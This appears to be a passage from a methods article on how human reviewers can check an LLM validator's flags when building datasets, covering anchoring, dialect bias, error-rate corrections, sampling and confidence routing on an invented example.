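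A second review can recover some of what blind review loses. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo relabelled short texts in 11 languages by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age group or diet. Annotators judged each text before seeing any model output. A senior expert then made the final decision on selected cases where a model disagreed with the annotators.

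The original human labels were usually right, but annotators had left out many that applied. Measured against the final labels, their precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but their recall was often only about 0.5. For example, annotators had not applied the label "vegetarian" to the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", but a model did. An LLM can therefore help find omissions even when people judge first.

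The recall of 0.5 is a poor estimate of how much people usually miss. Gao and colleagues rewrote the guidelines after the original labelling, so some of the apparent omissions may have been correct under the old rules. They also chose many texts because the model and the original labels disagreed on them, and used one main annotator per language.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The paper reports recall above 0.8 for both "male" and "female", so at least one of these labels must also have had precision above 0.9 and should have changed little. But Cohen's kappa between the original and final labels was only 0.23 for "male" and 0.17 for "female". The project also had no comparison group that saw the model's output first, so it can't measure how much anchoring the blind stage prevented.

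Blind review followed by a second look is practical, at least for small samples. For *RITE* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, three people labelled each case and could not change their labels once they saw the automatic labels and reasons. In *MIRROR* (2026), an author labelled 420 test items without seeing the automated scores, then examined the 42 disagreements. Forty came from software misreading a model's response, and only one was a labelling error. Without the second stage, the automatic labels would have looked much worse than they were.

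By contrast, the reviewer for *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, could see the model-assisted annotations and agreed with the main category in 84% of them. The paper rightly describes this as a measure of agreement, not accuracy.

### Mixing in items that passed

Hiding the verdict achieves little if every item in the queue is flagged, because the reviewer knows that the validator flagged them all. Adding passed items at random removes this clue and gives the reviewer a chance to find defects the validator missed. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) used a similar design, mixing labels that a model had rated reasonable and unreasonable to avoid steering its annotators. It did not measure whether this changed their answers.

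The benefit of human review is easier to establish for finding missed defects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food-assistance programme. Ordinary review of unflagged cases found errors the AI had missed, so the system depended less on the AI's detection rate. Flagged cases got no further review, which made the system more sensitive to reviewers' mistakes on them. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, but they are a reason to have a second person look at flagged items too.

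A builder can also measure anchoring by showing the model's verdict on a random part of the queue and hiding it on the rest. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) similarly compares image annotations made with and without a proposed label. If reviewers reject 60% of flagged items when they see the verdict and 40% when they don't, the verdict is influencing them.

### Evidence before reasons

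Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI's output help people check facts. Crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of workers saw different parts of the assistant's output. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence.

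| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Showing people the search results and quotations was the only approach that helped when the assistant was right without doing harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped most when they were right, but people followed them too often when they were wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also led people to follow wrong verdicts too often. The verdict alone had no significant effect.

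By a later round, the workers had become more accurate without help through practice, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were unaided. Experienced reviewers may therefore do best if they answer before getting any help.

For a dataset, the evidence could be the source document or the relevant rule. The reviewer can see the validator's reason after recording an answer, so that an invented reason cannot affect the first judgement. If the reviewer then changes the answer, the builder should keep both answers.

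### More than one reviewer

In the same fact-checking study, individual workers judged 75.1% of all 1,918 sentences correctly without help, and majority votes were correct on 80.6%. On the 280 difficult sentences, voting raised the accuracy of workers who saw quotations from 75.1% to 84.5%. Voting helps because different people make different mistakes, so it would probably help less if all the reviewers had seen the same flag and anchored on it.

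The reviewers should also answer without seeing each other's verdicts. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found in three preregistered experiments that showing people a second opinion alongside an AI's advice made them less likely to follow both bad and good advice. The effect was the same whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

Extra reviewers are most useful where models disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that LLMs labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time on texts where the LLMs disagreed. A dataset builder who can't afford two reviewers for every text could assign one to each text the LLMs label consistently and several to each text they disagree on.

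With only 60% agreement, a single final label would hide real uncertainty. The builder should keep the individual answers and calculate agreement from those that reviewers gave without seeing suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing everyone the same suggestions makes them agree more, even if the suggestions are wrong.

### Choosing the reviewers

At least one reviewer of "They be forgetting the drinks" should know African American English. Annotators in the 2019 research mentioned earlier were more lenient when they knew a tweet's likely dialect, so some false flags may survive review only because the reviewer mistakes dialect for hostility or carelessness. Sabadin and colleagues also describe a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

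Members of a targeted group are sometimes stricter than outsiders and sometimes more lenient. In *STAR* (2024), which tested chatbots with hostile prompts, members of the targeted group judged that 45% of the conversations broke the rules on hate speech or stereotypes, compared with 30% for outsiders. But in *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to content targeting Asian people. A review team made up only of outsiders could therefore wrongly flag more content about one group and miss more abuse of another.

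Chance and colleagues found very little agreement within communities about reclaimed slurs, so a dataset builder needs several reviewers from the same group and a rule for handling their disagreements. Neither *STAR* nor *ModelCitizens* compared how group members and outsiders respond to an LLM's flag. Group members might be quicker to reject a false flag on familiar language, but they could also anchor on the flag as other reviewers do, so they too should make their first judgement before seeing it.

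## Calculating what human review of flagged items can repair

This section compares human review schemes on an invented dataset of 9,000 restaurant reviews in standard English and 1,000 in a minority dialect. In each group, 8% of the reviews are defective, and the validator detects half of those. It wrongly flags 4% of the sound reviews in standard English and 20% of those in the dialect. The assumed 16-point gap is not extreme, since Törnberg measured average dialect gaps of about 9 points for toxicity and 77 for professional tone.

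| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Defective reviews | 720 | 80 |
| Caught | 360 | 40 |
| Missed | 360 | 40 |
| Sound reviews | 8,280 | 920 |
| Wrongly flagged | 331 | 184 |
| Flag precision | 52% | 18% |

If the builder automatically discards all 915 flagged reviews, the dataset loses 331 of the 8,280 sound reviews in standard English and 184 of the 920 in the dialect. The dialect's share of the sound reviews falls from 10% to 8.5%. The 400 defective reviews that the model didn't flag stay in and make up 4.4% of the remaining reviews.

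### What flag-only review restores

Perfect reviewers who read all 915 flagged reviews would restore the 515 sound ones and delete the 400 defective ones, so no sound reviews in the dialect would be lost. But they would never see the other 400 defective reviews, which were unflagged and would make up 4.2% of the finished dataset.

Real reviewers sometimes defer to the validator. If they wrongly uphold 30% of the false flags in both groups, the dataset loses 99 sound reviews in standard English (1.2%) and 55 in the dialect (6%). The share of sound reviews that a group loses is its false-flag rate multiplied by the share of false flags that reviewers uphold, so the five-to-one ratio between the groups stays the same as long as reviewers uphold the same share in both.

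This might hardly affect a model trained on the dataset, because the dialect would still supply 9.6% of the sound reviews. But a crowd worker who writes in the dialect would still be five times as likely to have a sound review rejected.

Adding reviewers reduces both losses but not the ratio between them. If three people judged each flag, the majority decided and their mistakes were independent, they would uphold about 22% of the false flags. The losses would be 4.3% of sound dialect reviews and 0.9% of other sound reviews, and the reviewing work would triple. To equalise the losses at 1.2%, reviewers would have to uphold only 6% of the false flags on dialect reviews, which is a reason to give those flags to people who know the dialect. Reviewers who don't know it might uphold half of those false flags, which would remove 10% of the sound dialect reviews.

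### Why flag-only review cannot reveal a low detection rate

The validator might also be worse at detecting defects in reviews written in the dialect. The table compares two situations that would look identical to someone who checked only the flagged dialect reviews.

| | Poor detection | Fewer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defective dialect reviews | 80 | 40 |
| Detection rate | 25% | 50% |
| False-flag rate | 20% | 19.2% |
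| Flags that reviewers uphold | 20 | 20 |
| Flags that reviewers overturn | 184 | 184 |
| Misses | 60 | 20 |

In both cases the reviewers uphold 20 flags and overturn 184, so the builder cannot tell whether the validator is missing three quarters of the defects or the dialect reviews contain fewer defects.

A builder who reviews only flagged items can discover that the validator over-flags a dialect, but not that it misses more of the dialect's defects. Dividing the 184 overturned flags by the 980 dialect reviews that nobody has found defective gives a false-flag rate of 18.8%, close to the true rate in either case. The estimate is close because defects are rare, so nearly all the reviews that passed are sound.

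### Estimating the share of defects from the flag rate

Some builders only want to know how many defects the dataset contains. The flag rate is a poor estimate because it includes false flags and leaves out misses, but a short calculation corrects for both. As in the formula for flag precision, *p* is the share of defective items, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-flag rate. Let *r* be the share of all items that the validator flags. Flags come from defective items that the validator catches and sound items that it flags by mistake:

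*r* = *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*d* − *f*)*p*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their version looks different because it uses sensitivity and specificity and counts "correct" as the positive result.

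The validator flags 7.68% of the standard English reviews, so the formula gives a defect rate of (7.68 − 4) / (50 − 4), or 8%. It flags 22.4% of the dialect reviews, and (22.4 − 20) / (50 − 20) is also 8%. But a builder who measured the false-flag rate only on standard English would calculate (22.4 − 4) / (50 − 4) for the dialect reviews and conclude that 40% were defective.

Using a single false-flag rate for the whole dataset is also misleading. The overall rate of 5.6% gives the right answer of 8% for the dataset as a whole, but applying it to each group gives 4.7% for standard English and 38% for the dialect. Builders who want to compare groups therefore have to estimate the error rates separately for each one.

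Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of defects differs between the items used to measure the judge's error rates and the dataset. Their result assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an item is defective. In the example, those errors also depend on dialect.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting an estimate with borrowed error rates can make it worse than leaving it uncorrected. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. In the raw verdicts, it was 12.7 points behind, and after both models were corrected with the same error rates, it was 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the 95% interval then ranged from Gemma being 64 points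 behind to 53 points ahead.

The interval was so wide because the formula divides by *d* − *f*, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers. When a judge flags sound and defective items at similar rates, small errors in those rates change the estimate a lot. In the invented dataset, *d* − *f* is 0.30 for the dialect. If the builder measured the dialect's false-flag rate as 19% instead of 20%, the estimated share of defects would rise from 8% to 11%, and if the builder measured it as 21%, the estimate would fall to 4.8%.

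Counting defects in a random sample can be more precise than correcting the validator's estimate for its errors. Suppose people label 350 dialect reviews and the builder uses those labels to estimate the validator's error rates. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The share of defects among the same 350 reviews would have a margin of about three points. The correction is more useful when the validator is accurate or when the builder already has reliable error rates for the group.

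A method called PPI++ combines the two approaches. It adjusts the defect rate in the human-labelled sample using the difference between the validator's flag rates in the sample and in the full dataset. The adjustment is smaller when the validator is worse. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

### How researchers used the correction in 2026

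The correction suits tasks where the judge is accurate and there is a lot of material to judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, assuming that the rates were the same across all of them.

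Correcting a rate with too few labels can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommended products that were missing from a catalogue. One catalogue had only three confirmed examples of missing products, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. A small dialect group could easily have the same problem.

The correction also fails if the validator flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge that checked conversations with transaction agents caught about a fifth of the known types of defect, and in one dataset it flagged nothing. The researchers calculate that if a judge this weak flagged a tenth of the turns, between 29% and 56% of them all might be defective. They treat that range as a rough illustration because they measured detection by type of defect, not by turn.

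When defects are rare, false flags are the larger problem. If 1% of reviews were defective, a validator with 50% detection and 4% false flags would flag about 4.5% of all reviews. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses this effect and adds that a correction for it will be wrong if the labelled sample is easier to judge than the rest of the data.

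*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of defects and the judge's error rates together, and limits the error rates to values that the human labels make plausible. A second version of the method does this separately for different parts of the data. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce. The paper divides the data by the judge's confidence, but a builder could divide it by dialect instead.

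### Sampling the items that passed

To estimate the misses directly, people have to read a random sample of the reviews that passed. If the share of defects among the passed reviews is *q*, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is (1 − *q*)^300, which is about 5% when *q* is 1%. A sample of 300 with no defects therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the defect share at about 1%. For other samples with no defects, the bound is approximately three divided by the sample size. An exact binomial formula also covers samples that contain defects. Three defects in 300, for example, give an upper bound of about 2.6%.

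In the invented dataset, a sample of 300 passed reviews in standard English would contain about 13 defective ones. From that, the builder could estimate that roughly 190 to 610 of the 8,309 passed reviews were defective. Since the reviewers had already confirmed 360 defects among the flagged items, the estimated detection rate would be between 37% and 65%. This range is wide, but checking only the flagged items would give no estimate of the detection rate.

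Each group needs its own sample. A random sample of 300 from all the passed reviews would include only about 26 in the dialect, and even if all 26 were sound, the upper bound on the dialect's defect rate would be 11%. A separate sample of 300 dialect reviews would contain about 23 defects if detection were poor and about eight if defects were rarer, so it could distinguish these two situations, which reviewing only flagged items could not. The sample would also cover a large share of the 776 passed dialect reviews. If all 300 proved sound, the builder could be 95% confident that no more than six defects remained among the rest.

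Reading 300 passed reviews from each group would still remove only about 28 of the 400 misses.

### Sending uncertain items to people

A random sample contains many easy items. Confidence routing instead accepts the validator's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the other items to people. The simplest version uses a fixed cut-off. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026), GPT-5 judged which of two stories was more like a third. It agreed with human annotators 81% of the time overall and 92.8% when it reported the highest confidence. But the test used only 100 sets of stories, and a cut-off that works on a small sample may do worse on new data.

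*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to choose the confidence cut-off with a statistical guarantee. A cheap model first judged which of two texts was better. If its confidence was below the cut-off, the pair went to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. A dataset builder could send those items to people.

To set the cut-offs, the builder chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and has people label a calibration set. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 items. Software starts with a very strict cut-off, counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels, and calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement that allows for sampling error. It lowers the cut-off step by step and stops before the bound exceeds 10%. With Jung and colleagues' settings, the accepted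 verdicts on new items of the same kind have at least a 90% chance of meeting the target.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random divisions of a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement. The method met the target 90.8% of the time. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every pair. When the researchers chose GPT-4's cut-off from the observed disagreement, without the upper bound, it met the target only 47.5% of the time.

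The method gave verdicts on 55.7% of the pairs. At that rate, people would have to judge about 4,400 items in a dataset of 10,000. These would also be the harder items. In a separate test on chatbot answers, human annotators agreed with each other less on the pairs that the system gave no verdict on (82%) than on the others (90%).

The guarantee covers only agreement with the human labels, which may be wrong. When several people had labelled a pair, Jung and colleagues used the majority's choice. If most annotators mistook a dialect for careless writing, a validator that made the same mistake could still meet the target.

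### Extensions in 2026

Jung and colleagues' procedure assumes that a model judge disagrees with people less often as its confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that this did not always hold for GPT-4. Jin, Tao and colleagues trained a small network to rank verdicts by how likely people were to agree with them, and the procedure then met its targets more often.

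A judge's confidence is an even less reliable guide to agreement when it has many options. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a higher confidence cut-off went with lower agreement. When Qwen2.5 72B judged summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five options and 34% with 20. Random ordering would give about 50%. Having the judge make a shortlist before choosing reduced the figure to 4% or less. A validator that sorts defects into many categories might have a similar problem, so it may be safer to ask it first whether the item is acceptable.

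In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an uncertain judge model search the web and try again before it abstains. This allowed it to judge more items at the same target error rate. Searching should help with factual labels, where the uncertainty may come from a missing fact. It is less likely to help a validator that confidently misreads a dialect.

### A validator can be confident and biased

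A guarantee can hold on average even when a validator makes far more errors on one group. Suppose the validator in the invented dataset is confident about 80% of the reviews in each group, and that 3% of its confident verdicts on standard English reviews are wrong, compared with 20% of those on dialect reviews.

| | Confident verdicts | Wrong | Share of the group's errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
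| Standard English | 7,200 | 216 | 31% |
| Dialect | 800 | 160 | 71% |
| Total | 8,000 | 376 | 41% |

Overall, 95.3% of the confident verdicts are right, which meets a 95% target, but for the dialect only 80% are right. People who review the 2,000 uncertain items correct more than two thirds of the errors in standard English but less than a third of those in the dialect.

Experiments support the concern, though none tested an LLM validator on dialect in this way. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap judge, JEV, that sent its uncertain cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. But JEV's confidence predicted its mistakes less well when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Dialect also affects how a text is written, so it might make a judge's confidence less reliable in the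 same way.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested older classifiers on five datasets. Accepting only the confident predictions always raised average accuracy, but it helped the worst-served group less. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, keeping the more confident half of predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On comments labelled for toxicity, accepting only confident predictions sometimes lowered the worst group's accuracy. The worst-served groups in these two tests had unusually many confident errors.

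Studies of conformal prediction, a related method that returns a set or range of answers with a stated chance of containing the truth, have found similar gaps. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), the target was 90% on average, but the answers included the truth 86.7% of the time for Black college graduates. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found shortfalls in 57 of 68 tests on high-risk groups of patients, mostly in groups defined by clinical risk rather than demographics.

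A validator might instead be less confident about items in the dialect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. People would then review more of those items, so they could correct more errors but would also have more chances to make their own.

The most direct safeguard is a separate calibration set for each group. To establish 95% agreement with 95% confidence, a builder needs at least 59 accepted verdicts in a group, all of them correct. A random calibration set of 500 would contain only about 50 dialect reviews, too few to establish this for the dialect even if the validator were perfect. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* also found that cut-offs based on few observations could widen the gaps between groups.

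*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts the judge's confidence so that each level of confidence matches the actual results within every chosen group. This reduced known biases on five benchmarks. Both approaches require the builder to know which group an item belongs to, and automatic dialect detectors make many mistakes.

### What each scheme costs

The figures in the table hold if reviewers make no mistakes and each review takes one human judgement. The figures for confidence routing also require that 400 of the confident verdicts are flags and that 204 of these flags are false, 66 in standard English and 138 in the dialect.

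| Scheme | Human judgements | Sound standard reviews lost | Sound dialect reviews lost | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic discard | 0 | 331 | 184 | 400 |
| Flag-only review | 915 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| All flags and 300 passed reviews from each group | 1,515 | 0 | 0 | About 372 |
| All flags and every dialect review | 1,691 | 0 | 0 | 360 |
| Uncertain reviews only | 2,000 | 66 | 138 | 172 |
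| All flags and uncertain passes | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 172 |
| Uncertain standard reviews and every dialect review | 2,800 | 66 | 0 | 150 |
| Full review | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These totals leave out the labels needed for calibration. Confidence routing might need 500 labels to set a cut-off for the whole dataset and several hundred more for the dialect. There are only 1,000 dialect reviews, so having people read all of them would be simpler and not much more expensive.

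Reviewing only the uncertain items takes more than twice as many judgements as flag-only review. It still loses 15% of the sound reviews written in dialect, because the builder discards confident flags without checking them. Having people check those 400 flags as well prevents the loss.

Reviewers also find defects most often among the flags, one for every 2.3 they read, compared with one for every 6.5 uncertain passes and one for every 44 of the 7,600 confident passes. A builder with limited reviewing time should therefore review all the flags first, then the uncertain passes, and only sample the confident passes, with a separate sample for the dialect.
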